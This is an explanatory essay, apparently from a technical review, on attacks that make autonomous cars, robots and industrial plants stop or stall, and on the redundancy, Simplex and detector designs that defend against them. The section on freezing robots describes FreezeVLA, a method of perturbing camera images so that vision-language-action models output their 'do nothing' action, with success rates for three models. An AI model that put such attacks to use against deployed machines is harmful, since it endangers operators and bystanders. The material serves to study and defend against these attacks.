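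Like the margin in a safety filter, the buffer allows for errors in the measured distance. Suppose the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the car passes as close as its buffer allows. It would touch the object about once in 31,600 passes with a 0.4 m buffer, and about once in 630, or fifty times as often, with a 0.295 m buffer. The buffer also gives the car time to react. A person who steps out from behind a box at 1.5 m/s takes 0.8 seconds to cross a 1.2 m buffer and 0.2 seconds to cross a 0.295 m one.

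Wan and colleagues did not measure how many collisions a smaller buffer would cause, but they warn that the current values may already reflect careful tuning for safety. They suggest a buffer that shrinks as the car slows down, or software that recognises suspicious arrangements of objects, and leave both for future work. Their experiments show that an attacker can force stops with little effort, but not that designers can prevent those stops without giving up much safety.

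Some of the planning invariants are also easier to accept than others. A car clearly should not wait indefinitely for a parked bicycle. A person standing at a crosswalk is a harder case, because they may be about to cross, and a planner that ignored everyone standing still would eventually hit someone. But a careful human driver would slow down, look and then creep forward, so stopping permanently is wrong even if hesitating at first is right.

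The tested planners are old, and robotaxi companies do not publish theirs. Attackers can still make newer software brake by other means. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024), a review, cites an attack on Apollo 7.0 that altered sensor data as the car drove and caused emergency braking or collisions. That attack deceived the car's perception, so it does not show whether Baidu has changed the planner's thresholds.

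For commercial cars, Wan and colleagues point to a video of a Waymo that got stuck beside traffic cones that were not blocking its way. The car's display showed the cones correctly, so they suspect the planner was at fault, although Waymo has not published a cause. The car asked remote operators for help twice, which made matters worse, and a road crew had to come out. The delay lasted more than ten minutes.

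### Images that freeze a robot

Robots controlled by vision-language-action models can stop for reasons unrelated to caution. These models move a robot by producing a series of codes, one of which means "finished" or "do nothing". *FreezeVLA* describes small alterations to camera images that make this code the most likely output, whatever instruction the robot receives. The researchers first searched for instruction wordings that resisted the attack, then adjusted the image until the attack worked on those too.

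No pixel changed by more than 4 steps on a brightness scale of 255. The altered images froze OpenVLA 95.4% of the time, SpatialVLA 73.3% and π0 59.8%, an average of 76.2%. Random noise of the same strength froze OpenVLA in 8.3% of cases and never froze the other two models, so the effect depends on the design of the pattern. It also depends on strength, since the attack almost never worked on SpatialVLA when changes were limited to a single step.

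Freezing a robot has a practical advantage for an attacker over misdirecting it. An arm that moves the wrong way can change the camera's view, which makes the altered image lose its effect, while a frozen robot's camera keeps the same view. An operator may also mistake a frozen robot for one that has finished its task. The safety filters that protect robot arms from collisions would be unlikely to help, because a stationary arm normally satisfies every limit on distance and speed.

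The experiments have two large limits. The attacker needed full access to the model's internal parameters, and all the tests used simulation benchmarks. That access is easier to get because all three models are open-source. But the researchers altered the images digitally, and a pattern in front of a real camera would also have to work despite changes in angle, distance and lighting.

In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 58 studies of attacks on robots and similar machines and found relatively few that directly targeted execution and availability. They count *FreezeVLA* among these attacks, as well as false warnings that make robots stop or refuse to act. They argue that making a robot unavailable at a critical moment can matter as much as making it do something dangerous.

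### Answers that come too late

An attacker can also slow a machine's reactions by giving it too much to compute. A car's tracking software matches the objects detected in each camera image with those it is already tracking. With $M$ tracked objects and $N$ new detections, it may have to compare $M \times N$ pairs. An attack called SlowTrack fills the images with phantom objects. According to Gu and colleagues, it raised the average number of tracked objects from about 20 to 1,678 on one vehicle-grade computer, and the tracking time from 3 to 140 milliseconds. In simulations with Apollo, cars crashed in about 95% of runs under this attack and about 30% under earlier ones.

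Some delaying attacks do not need access to the car's images. One projected patterns into the scene and delayed perception by 2.5 seconds on average. Another sent messages to cars that share their sensor data and raised per-frame processing time above 3 seconds on a real vehicle testbed.

A dramatic slowdown in one stage can still be harmless to the car as a whole. If a stage normally takes a fraction $f$ of the total time and an attack slows it down by a factor $A$, the whole process slows down by

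$$A_{\text{total}} = 1 + f(A - 1)$$

SlowTrack slowed tracking by a factor of 454 on average but the whole camera system by only 28, which is consistent with tracking normally taking about 6% of the system's processing time. If such a system usually needs 50 milliseconds and must respond within 100, an attacker would have to slow tracking by a factor of about 18 to make the car miss a deadline.

Gu and colleagues also describe an independent evaluation, EVADE, that found several of these attacks impractical. It tested four attacks on the step that removes duplicate detections, using 15 versions of a common detector and seven kinds of hardware. An attack built for one version did not work on others. On graphics processors, the attacks could not create enough phantom objects to exceed a time limit of 100 to 500 milliseconds. EVADE did not test attacks on the tracker, such as SlowTrack, so its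 results apply to only part of the field.

Defences against delay involve the same trade-off. A designer can limit how many objects each stage accepts, which keeps processing time short but may discard real pedestrians in a crowd. Alternatively, the car can stop whenever an answer is late, which replaces a possible collision with a forced stop. Supporters of stopping when in doubt would call that a good exchange. But if forced caution counts as a successful attack, the attacker has still chosen when the car stops, and the more reliable the fallback, the more reliably the attacker can trigger a stop.

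### Pedestrians who know that the car will yield

Someone who knows a self-driving car's rules can stop it without any equipment. Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, compared a street crossing to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Pedestrians usually give way to cars, even where they have priority, because they would be hurt far worse in a collision and the driver might be drunk or distracted. A self-driving car has no drunk or distracted driver, so if it can brake in time, the pedestrian can step out safely.

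Invented payoffs show how much this changes. In each cell the pedestrian's payoff comes first and the car's second.

| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian waits | −2, −2 | −1, 0 |
| Pedestrian crosses | 0, −1 | −1,000, −100 |

Going first costs nothing, waiting for the other costs 1, and a stand-off in which both wait costs each of them 2. Let $q$ be the chance that the car keeps going. A pedestrian who crosses can expect $-1000q$, and one who waits can expect $-q - 2(1-q) = q - 2$. Crossing is the better choice when

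$$-1000q > q - 2, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q < \tfrac{2}{1001}$$

The pedestrian should therefore wait unless fewer than about one car in 500 would fail to yield. Human drivers are not that dependable, so people wait. For a car that always yields, $q$ is zero and crossing is always better. Pedestrians can make such a car wait at every encounter, and it can prevent this only by giving up the rule that makes it safe.

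On a busy street these small losses add up quickly. Suppose that pedestrians arrive at random, $\lambda$ of them per second on average, and never wait for the car. If the car needs a clear gap of $\tau$ seconds to get past, its average wait is

$$\frac{e^{\lambda\tau} - \lambda\tau - 1}{\lambda}$$

A vehicle that needs a 5-second gap between pedestrians waits an average of 3.6 seconds when one pedestrian arrives every five seconds, 17 seconds when one arrives every two seconds, and more than two minutes when one arrives every second. A person could therefore hold up traffic just by walking back and forth.

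Millard-Ball expected self-driving cars to be slow in dense city centres for this reason, and thought they might also cut in front of each other, each relying on the other to brake. He did not think this was entirely bad. Cities could respond with fences and stricter enforcement, or they could accept that pedestrians had taken back the streets. Whether this counts as an attack on the car depends partly on who should have priority.

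Carscoops' *PSA* describes a September 2026 video of a man who hid behind a pole and jumped into the road in front of a Tesla Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. The car stopped, and stopped again when he repeated the trick. It performed perfectly by the usual measure of safety, but a Jeep got stuck behind it and had to change lanes.

Game theory suggests that the car should sometimes refuse to yield. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) proposes that a car threaten other road users with punishment in later encounters if they exploit it, and tests the idea with human participants. In the example above, a one-in-500 chance of collision would be enough of a threat to work, but a car that meets hundreds of pedestrians a day would soon have to carry out that threat.

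A milder threat may be enough. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested this approach with a real automated vehicle and human subjects, and found signs that the pedestrians were avoiding an invasion of their personal space as well as a collision. Suppose a car that edges uncomfortably close gives the pedestrian a penalty of 4 instead of 1,000. The car then has to edge close in more than 40% of encounters to make waiting worthwhile, but nobody gets hurt. This might persuade an ordinary pedestrian in a hurry, but it would do little to deter a protester who wants the car to stop and knows that it will.

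### Traffic cones and a dead-end street

Activists from a group called Safe Street Rebel stopped robotaxis with traffic cones in July 2023. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reports that they timed their "Week of Cone" to come just before a state regulator's hearing on expanding the two companies' services. They complained that the cars stopped in the wrong places and blocked buses and emergency vehicles, though their protest made more of the cars stop.

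Refusing to drive with an unknown object on the hood is a sensible rule, but it becomes a weakness when nobody is in the car to remove the object. A taxi driver would take the cone off and drive on, losing perhaps half a minute, while an empty robotaxi has to wait for someone else to do it. Cruise told Taylor that the cones had little effect on its fleet, but that obstructing the cars risked causing congestion.

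Riley Walz's prank, in which he had 50 people call Waymos to a dead-end street, was also cheap. *Road to nowhere* (Bedigan, 2025) quotes Walz calling it the first "Waymo DDOS", or distributed denial of service. Nobody got into the cars, which drove away after about ten minutes, and Waymo charged a $5 no-show fee for each. If all 50 people paid it, the attack cost $250. Each car was held up for minutes, but Waymo stopped offering rides within two blocks all night, so most of the lost service came from the company's response.

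Neither case fits Wan and colleagues' definition exactly. A cone on the hood is a direct obstruction, and the cars in the dead end were not being cautious. Both cases support the broader claim that people will attack a service just to stop it, for politics or for fun. But the damage was small. Walz recalled three or four human drivers who laughed and drove around the robotaxis. He compared the crowd of cars to the end of a big concert.

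### What an attacker gains

Anyone can block a road by leaving a van across it. If that works just as well, there is little reason to worry about boxes beside the road, and those who consider forced caution a successful attack need to explain what an attacker gains by exploiting the vulnerability instead.

The clearest gain is deniability. Two cardboard boxes beside a road look like litter, whereas a van has a licence plate and is obviously the problem. Human drivers pass the boxes without trouble, so a police officer arriving at the scene finds what looks like a broken-down robotaxi, and the operator may spend days looking for a fault in its own car. Wan and colleagues suggest that a rival company might have a motive for such an attack, since the public would probably blame the operator.

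How far an attack scales depends on the method. Every car with the same software has the same flaw, so an attacker who finds it once can use it against the whole fleet until the company changes the code, but someone still has to put boxes on each street. Fake ride orders don't require anyone on the street. In 2022, attackers used them to send Yandex taxis to one Moscow address. Artificial intelligence may also make flaws easier to find. Louay Abdelkader, a product director at the software company QNX, told Hong that attackers can now find and exploit weaknesses much faster, though QNX sells software to carmakers and has an interest in the warning.

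An attacker can also choose where to force a stop. Wan and colleagues mention highway exit ramps, where sudden braking could cause a rear-end collision, and the road outside a fire station, where a stopped car could delay a fire engine. The boxes do nothing until a robotaxi comes along, whereas a van blocking the same spots would attract attention before the emergency began. A forced stop in such places can injure people, so the argument no longer depends on counting lost time as a harm in itself.

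Supporters of stopping when in doubt can reply that operators have remedies that don't make the car less cautious. They can send someone to move it, ban customers who place fake orders, or correct a rule once an attacker has exposed it. Those remedies work on a quiet street, where a ten-minute delay is tolerable, but they may come too late if the car has stopped outside a fire station.

The reply also works better for some flaws than others. Waiting for a parked bicycle protects nobody, so Baidu could correct that rule without making the car less safe. But narrowing the gap beside a cardboard box to defeat an attacker would bring back some of the risk that the gap was there to prevent.

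## The case that better design removes most of the trade-off

The simulated car that stopped for good between two cardboard boxes could only drive on normally or stop. On the third view, its designers created this dilemma. Suppose the car could also creep past at 1 m/s, and that it reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². It could then stop in 0.37 seconds, after moving about 0.28 m, whereas at 15 m/s it would need almost 22 m. With the boxes 0.7 m from the car's sides, a person stepping out at 1.5 m/s would take 0.47 seconds to reach it. The car could keep moving and still stop in time, so the attacker would gain only a short delay.

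Supporters of this view say that safety and performance conflict mainly because machines rely on inputs that an attacker can control, or because they have only one fallback. Bulusu gives the first point some support in his survey, where he identifies misplaced trust in sensors as a weakness common to drones, cars, industrial plants and medical devices. Designers can add extra sensors, authenticate messages, and provide backup controllers and fallbacks milder than a full stop.

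### Finding the true state when some sensors are false

Suppose a car has two range sensors, and one puts the nearest obstacle at 40 m and the other at 5 m. The software can detect the disagreement but can't determine which reading is false. Because the obstacle might be 5 m away, the car must stop, so an attacker who controls either sensor can stop it at will. With a third sensor, the readings might be 40, 40 and 5 m. If the attacker controls at most one sensor, at least one of the two matching readings must be genuine, so the obstacle is 40 m away and the car can continue.

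*Secure state estimation* extends this reasoning to a machine's whole state, such as its position and speed. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) assumed that the attacker controlled a limited number of sensors but could falsify their readings by any amount. They proved that no method can guarantee a correct estimate if the attacker controls half or more of the sensors.

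Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, gave an exact condition for linear systems. With up to $s$ corrupted sensors, software can recover the state if and only if the system stays *observable* after the removal of any $2s$ sensors. Observable means that the remaining readings, collected over time, are enough to work out the state. If each of $p$ sensors could reveal the state on its own, the condition becomes

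$$p \ge 2s + 1$$

A car therefore needs three such sensors to withstand one corrupted sensor, and five to withstand two.

The number is $2s$ because two explanations may fit the same readings, one treating up to $s$ sensors as false and the other up to $s$ different sensors. The sensors that both explanations accept would give the same readings in either case, so they cannot show which explanation is correct. In the example with two range sensors, there is no sensor that both explanations accept.

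The car's speed gives the software a partial check on the range sensors. If the car is closing on the obstacle at 10 m/s, a genuine range reading must fall by 10 m every second, so the software can reject a reading that stays at 5 m. But an attacker who subtracts 35 m from every reading would pass this test, because the false distance falls at the correct rate. A speed sensor therefore cannot replace the third range sensor.

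The calculation can also be slow. Checking every possible set of 5 corrupted sensors among 20 means checking 15,504 combinations. Fawzi and colleagues note that finding the smallest set of false sensors is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. They propose a quicker method that chooses the state with the smallest total disagreement. For the three range readings, it solves

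$$\hat{d} = \arg\min_d \big(|40-d| + |40-d| + |5-d|\big) = 40$$

The total disagreement with the readings is 35 m if the obstacle is 40 m away, and 70 m if it is 5 m away. Averaging the readings would put the obstacle at 28 m, which matches none of them. The quicker method can fail in cases that a full search would solve.

A theorem by Fawzi and colleagues directly supports the third view. They considered a plant where a local controller has trusted wiring to the sensors, while a remote supervisor receives the same readings over a network open to attack. They proved that engineers can usually tune the local controller so that the supervisor withstands the largest possible number of false readings, "without compromising the control performance". The proof covers linear systems and ignores measurement noise, so a real plant might not do as well.

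More recent work aims to keep a machine running during a long attack. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) describes software that uses imperfect alarms to estimate which sensors are reliable. In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, the software did much better than existing estimators, particularly when the attack was long or affected several sensors.

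### A drone with two possible positions

A machine with too few sensors to identify the false one may still be able to move. The filter in *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) computes every state consistent with the readings, assuming that at most one reading is false, and permits only actions that are safe in all of those states. The car with readings of 40 m and 5 m would still have to stop, but a drone in an open area often has room to move safely whichever of two possible positions is correct.

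Tan and colleagues tested the new filter on a real drone flying a loop inside a 6 m square. They altered one of two copies of its position reading in four ways. With an ordinary safety filter, the drone left the square in three of the four tests. When they switched on the new filter, the drone returned to the square and resumed its route.

In one test, the drone stayed farther from one side of the square than it needed to. The attack had added 1.5 m to its measured position. A constant shift like this is consistent with the drone's measured speed, so the filter probably had to treat the false position as possible, which made part of the square unusable. If the filter finds no action that is safe in every possible state, it makes the drone hover, so an attacker might still be able to stop the drone.

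The drone carried two flight controllers, two sets of sensors and a separate computer, and the team modified its landing gear to save weight. However, the two position readings in the flight tests were copies from the same controller, so the tests did not show how the filter handles the ordinary differences between readings from two real sets of sensors. Tan and colleagues published the drone's routes but not the time it lost, so its loss of performance is known only roughly.

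### A fast controller and a simple backup

Good measurements do not help if the software responds badly to them. The *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered, addresses this with two controllers. A fast controller, which may be a neural network that nobody can fully verify, normally runs the machine. A monitor determines when to switch to a simple controller that engineers have verified.

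Engineers first used the Simplex architecture to test new controllers safely, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025). *S3A* (2012) used it to defend against malware by putting the simple controller and the monitor on a separate chip that an infection of the main processor would not reach.

The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while the machine can still recover. Engineers therefore calculate a *recoverable region*, the set of states from which the simple controller can always bring the machine back to safety. The fast controller stays in control as long as its next action would keep the machine inside that region.

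For a car approaching an obstacle at distance $d$, with speed $v$, reaction time $t$ and braking rate $a$, the region is

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d$$

At 15 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the simple controller must take over about 20 m from the obstacle. If engineers can prove only that the brakes achieve 3 m/s², it must take over at 39 m. A better proof, or better brakes, would let the fast controller drive for another 19 m at no extra risk. Simplex can therefore remove caution caused by uncertainty about what the backup can do, but it still needs a correct value for $d$.

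The monitor also needs a rule for switching back. Nesti and colleagues tested Simplex on a pendulum balancing upright, using an index that was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. The simple controller took over when the index reached 1 and returned control only after it fell below 0.1, which prevented rapid switching. The whole exchange with the neural network took up to 3.98 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond cycle, so a slower network would have missed its deadline.

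In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) measured both safety and freedom of movement. Their wheeled robot had to stay within 1 m of its path. It had two backup controllers, one that could recover from a wider range of errors and one that recovered faster. In each of 1,000 simulated runs per design, the researchers reversed the fast controller's steering for three seconds.

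The robot never broke the 1 m limit in these simulations. With both backups, the monitor let it drift an average of 0.44 m from the path before switching, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m with each backup alone. Adding the second backup therefore gave the fast controller slightly more freedom without making the robot unsafe.

The real robot did not match the equations as closely. When the monitor looked only one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead, the robot strayed by as much as 11 m. When it looked half a second ahead, each backup used alone kept the robot within the limit in every intervention (86 in total). With both backups available, the robot broke the limit in 3 of 43 interventions.

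Looking 0.75 seconds ahead prevented every violation, but only because the monitor switched earlier and restricted the fast controller more. Some of the trade-off therefore returned when the mathematical model was inaccurate. The monitor needed at most 4.13 milliseconds of computing time in each 50-millisecond cycle. Verifying one backup in advance took about 100 minutes on a laptop.

### Fallbacks short of a stop

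A *fail-safe* system stops when something goes wrong, while a *fail-operational* system continues at a reduced level. Aircraft need to be fail-operational because they cannot stop in the air. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a preset manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

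A road vehicle can slow down before it resorts to stopping. Suppose an attack makes a car's sensors unreliable along 300 m of road. If the car slows from 15 m/s to 5 m/s, it loses 40 seconds. If it stops and waits ten minutes for help, it loses fifteen times as much. Slowing down therefore makes the attack less worthwhile, although it does not defeat it.

Nesti and colleagues tested graded speed limits on a small rover in a corridor. The safe controller capped the rover's speed at 1.5 m/s near a wall or obstacle and at 1 m/s when it got closer, and stopped the rover only when it was closer still. They then simulated an attack that doubled the neural network's speed commands, allowing up to 2 m/s. In the run they reported, the rover swerved more than usual but finished the 20 m course without a safety stop.

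This result shows the benefit of graded limits, but the attack was mild. It affected only the neural network, while the monitor kept its own lidar readings and had no internet connection. Choosing the distances also still involved a trade-off. Nesti and colleagues kept the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor only 2 m wide.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, compared a graded response to missed obstacles with a single response. In the earlier *Perception Simplex* design, a simple lidar detector made the car brake hard for any nearby obstacle the neural network had missed, including some in the next lane. The new design also uses the network's estimate of where the lanes are. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, eases off the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores the rest.

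They ran each design ten times in each of two simulated situations, and made the neural network miss the obstacle every time.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes finished, obstacle in next lane | Average time of finished routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

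None of the cars hit the obstacle in the next lane. The graded response therefore kept the older design's protection and finished six more routes, although it was still slower than the neural network alone. Ten runs are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car stopped and failed to finish under both Simplex designs. In a separate simulation, the safety layer sent the planner the obstacle's location before ordering a stop. The car changed lanes in time and finished in 29 of 39 runs.

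Bansal and colleagues conclude that "high performance and strong safety guarantees need not be competing objectives". Their guarantee assumes that every sensor works, that obstacles are stationary and that the lane estimate is correct. An attacker could try to break the last assumption by shifting the apparent lane markings while hiding an obstacle, so that the car eases off when it should brake.

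Their own analysis shows that the new design is weaker in this case. Let $f_1$ be the chance that a lane error causes a failure directly, $f_2$ the chance that an undetected obstacle does, and $f_3$ the chance that a lane error misleads the safety layer. When both errors occur, the chances of failure are

$$\text{old design: } f_1 \qquad \text{new design: } f_1 + f_2 f_3 - f_1 f_2 f_3$$

If all three are 50%, the chance of failure is 50% with the old design, 62.5% with the new one, and 75% with the neural network alone. Bansal and colleagues accept the extra risk to get better performance. That is reasonable if the two errors rarely happen together by accident, but an attacker may be able to cause both at once.

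More modes also mean more testing. A machine with five modes has 20 possible switches from one mode to another, and each could go wrong. On the circular track that Jäger and colleagues examined most closely, the robot with two backups broke its limit after switching directly to the faster backup.

### Authenticated messages

A car can also stop because of a forged message. Authentication prevents most forgeries. The sender uses a secret key to compute a short code from the message and the time, and the receiver discards any message whose code is wrong or out of date. An outsider without the key cannot invent a valid warning or replay an old one, so the car can brake hard for genuine warnings without braking for an outsider's forgeries.

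The extra authentication code takes up space and time. A message on a car's classic CAN bus carries at most eight bytes of data, so a four-byte code would use half that space. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Waving the Double-Edged Sword*, point out that radio links between vehicles also have little spare capacity for authentication. In heavy traffic, safety messages may arrive several seconds apart, and a car at 15 m/s travels 45 m in three seconds.

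Trusted messages can also help a car check its sensors. Liu and colleagues suggest that roadside equipment could transmit the state of a traffic light directly, so that tampering with the car's view of the light would achieve little. Roadside cameras could confirm whether an obstacle exists. Power grid operators can also allow a device to report measurements but not to issue commands.

However, authentication proves who sent a message but not whether it is true. Liu and colleagues describe a compromised car that makes another car brake by falsely reporting that a pedestrian is about to step out from behind a bus. Roadside sensors are easier to attack than a moving car's sensors because they stay in one place, and a single false reading from one can reach many vehicles. Authentication also cannot protect a camera or lidar from misleading light, because light reflected from an object carries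 no authentication code.

### Shared weaknesses

The argument for extra sensors depends on how many an attacker can corrupt together. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of deceiving each of three sensors, and the attempts are independent. The chance of deceiving at least two is 2.8%. But if all three are the same model of lidar and one device deceives them together, the chance is 10%, the same as for a single sensor.

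A majority vote can make the outcome worse. Suppose an obstacle is 5 m away and an attacker makes two of the car's three sensors show 40 m. The majority reading is 40 m, so the car drives on and hits the obstacle. A car with only two sensors, one false and one genuine, would have stopped. The vote is safe only if no more sensors are false than the designer assumed. Mixing lidar, radar and cameras makes that assumption easier to defend, although some objects deceive more than one type of sensor.

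Drones in a swarm can check their satellite-derived positions by comparing the distances between them. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) shows that this check misses an attack that shifts every drone by the same amount, because the distances do not change. The proposed remedy is a position reference independent of the swarm's relative measurements. Such references can drift, which limits how small a shift the swarm can detect.

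### Who pays, and when

Redundancy also replaces much of the performance loss with spending on equipment. In the earlier traffic example, the wider gap that allowed for distance errors reduced a lane's capacity even when nobody was attacking. Independent sensors could let cars keep the shorter gap, but every owner would have to buy and maintain them. If they cost an extra $1,000 per car and each needless stop costs $10, they pay for themselves only after preventing 100 stops.

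Supporters of better design can fairly reply that an operator knows the cost of the extra sensors in advance, whereas an attacker can raise the cost of forced stops by attacking more often. The calculation also leaves out the accidents that the sensors would prevent. Even so, the sensors may be worthwhile for a robotaxi company but not for the maker of a cheap delivery robot.

### Attacks on the switching rule

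An attacker who cannot take over the simple controller may still be able to trigger it. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (2022) simulates a car whose simple controller slows it whenever it gets too close to the car in front. A hostile driver in front could use that rule to slow the car repeatedly. In the simulations by Jäger and colleagues, the robot with two backups took about 2.5 seconds to recover from each fault. An attacker who triggered a similar recovery every ten seconds would keep the robot in its backup mode a quarter of the time.

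Noise can also trigger the switch. The robot's monitor estimated the curve of the path from nearby points. Jäger and colleagues found that using only a few points made the estimate sensitive to noise and caused needless interventions. Using more points smoothed out the noise but could hide a sharp bend. An attacker might therefore add noise to make the robot switch too often, or exploit the smoothing to make it switch too late. Jäger and colleagues tested faults rather than attacks, so their results do not show how easily an attacker could do either.

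The harm from a triggered switch depends on how the system recovers. Nesti's rover sped up again automatically when it left a speed-limited zone, but after a full safety stop it waited for a person to approve the restart. An attacker who could trigger only the speed limits would have to keep attacking to keep the rover slow, whereas a single false obstacle close in front of it could stop it until someone approved the restart.

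## Can a machine tell a false alarm from a real hazard?

A rover that stops for a false obstacle and waits for a person to restart it has lost time needlessly, but it may have had no way to tell that the obstacle was false. The three views first disagree about whether a machine can tell the difference. If it can check alarms quickly and reliably, it can stop for real hazards and ignore false ones, as supporters of better design hope. If it cannot, its designers have to weigh the chance that an alarm is real against the consequences of stopping needlessly and of ignoring a real hazard.

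### When to obey an alarm

An engineer who expects only random faults would stop the machine when a hazard's probability times its harm exceeds the cost of a needless stop. A more exact version of this rule counts that cost only when the alarm is false. If $p$ is the probability that an alarm is real, $C_{\text{stop}}$ the cost of a needless stop and $C_{\text{harm}}$ the cost of carrying on into a real hazard, stopping is cheaper on average when

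$$p\,C_{\text{harm}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{stop}}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C_{\text{stop}}}{C_{\text{stop}} + C_{\text{harm}}}$$

If the harm from ignoring a real hazard is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, a robot should stop whenever the chance that an alarm is real exceeds 1 in 1,001. It should therefore stop even when 999 of every 1,000 alarms are fake.

The threshold rises if stopping is dangerous. Gu and colleagues note that a robot that stalls or acts late can collide with something, drop its load or freeze partway through handling an object. If these risks make a needless stop ten times as bad, the threshold becomes 1 in 101.

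When nobody can verify the alarms, an attacker can exploit this rule to stop a machine at will or to make it ignore real hazards. For example, a warehouse robot might receive one genuine warning a month and lose two minutes each time it stops. If missing a real hazard is considered 1,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the robot should obey warnings until the attacker sends more than 1,000 fakes a month, which would cause about 33 hours of stops. Above that number, a robot following the rule ignores every warning, including the genuine one.

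With $f$ fake warnings and one real one each month, the rule limits the operator's monthly loss to the smaller of $f C_{\text{stop}}$ and $C_{\text{harm}}$. The attacker can make the alarm worthless, but the operator is then no worse off than with a robot that had no alarm. If safety is an absolute constraint, the loss has no such limit, because the robot keeps stopping however many warnings are fake.

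Checking each alarm can work better than either choice, even if the check is imperfect. The table shows how many real hazards the check can miss before the robot would do better to stop at every alarm. It assumes the same cost ratio and a check that dismisses almost every fake alarm.

| Share of alarms that are real | Largest share of real hazards the check may miss |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000 |
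| 1 in 10 | 1 in 111 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Almost all |

When most alarms are real, a check must be extremely reliable to justify ignoring one. As the share of fake alarms grows, a less reliable check becomes acceptable, so an attacker who sends enough fakes can push the operator into relying on a check that misses one real hazard in ten.

### Comparing measurements with predictions

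Engineers at an industrial plant can often check an alarm or a sensor reading against physics. If a valve is open and a pump is off, the water in a tank should rise at a known rate. Software can predict the next measurement, $\hat{y}_k$, and subtract it from the actual one, $y_k$. The difference is the *residual*:

$$r_k = y_k - \hat{y}_k$$

The simplest detector, like the one Stafström and colleagues studied, raises an alarm when the size of the residual exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Lowering $\tau$ reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms.

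*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) compared such detectors on a room-sized water treatment plant. One stage adds acid to the water to keep its pH near 7. Below pH 5, the water would damage filter membranes and pipes. The simple detector detected an attack in which the researchers faked a high pH reading to keep the acid pump running. It missed another in which they made the pump keep running after "off" commands while reporting that it had stopped.

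A detector with a memory noticed both attacks. It keeps a running total of the residuals, known as a CUSUM (cumulative sum) statistic:

$$S_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; S_k + |r_k| - \delta\big)$$

The constant $\delta$ is slightly larger than a typical residual, so the total stays near zero in normal operation. If a small error persists, the total grows until it passes $\tau$ and triggers an alarm.

These attackers made no effort to hide. Urbina and colleagues then assumed an attacker who knows the prediction model, the test and the threshold, and always stays just below the threshold. The detection rate for such an attacker is zero, and it stays zero if the threshold is lowered, because the attacker adjusts. The researchers therefore measured how far the attacker could push the process in a given time, and compared that with the average time between false alarms.

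A hypothetical example shows why the memory still helps. A sensor measures the water level once a second, and the software predicts each reading from the one before. If the simple detector has a threshold of 1 cm, an attacker can add 1 cm every second without raising an alarm and falsify the level by 60 cm within a minute. Against a CUSUM detector with $\tau$ = 1 cm and $\delta$ = 0.2 cm, the attacker can add 1.2 cm in the first second but only 0.2 cm in each later one, for a total of 13 cm after a minute.

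The real tank overflowed 0.3 m above the level at which the controller should have closed the inlet. Urbina and colleagues ran 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes each. The simple detector prevented a spill only at thresholds so low that false alarms were frequent. The CUSUM detector could prevent one while giving a false alarm every 170 minutes. On the pH stage, however, the detectors could only delay the attacker. With the best prediction model, the pH took more than five minutes to fall to 5, compared with less than three for two others.

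A detector that raises one false alarm every 170 minutes can be good enough to alert a human operator, but it is a poor basis for shutting the plant down automatically. An operator could probably look into the roughly eight false alarms a day. Over a year, though, there are about 3,100, so if one real attack happens each year, an alarm has about a 1 in 3,100 chance of being real. If the harm from an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless shutdown, that chance would have to be above about 1 in 1,000 to justify stopping the plant.

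Urbina and colleagues call the response to alerts one of the biggest challenges for future work. They describe an earlier design in which a controller that suspected its sensors stopped using them and estimated the plant's state from its own commands. The designers made sure that responding this way to a false alarm would never be unsafe. Such a design makes a mistaken response less harmful, so the plant can react to weaker evidence, even though the alarms are no more accurate.

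They also found ways to restrict the attacker without causing more false alarms. In data from a large American water utility, they identified 4,310 pairs of closely related signals. Predicting a signal from its partner as well as from its own past limited what an attacker could do by corrupting only one of them.

In a simulated power grid, an attacker who had taken over an actuator could hold the frequency well away from 60 Hz if the controller reacted only to the present error. When the controller also reacted to the accumulated error, the frequency returned to 60 Hz, and the attacker had to fade out the attack to stay hidden. Reacting to the accumulated error did not help against false sensor readings, and several such controllers running side by side can destabilise a grid.

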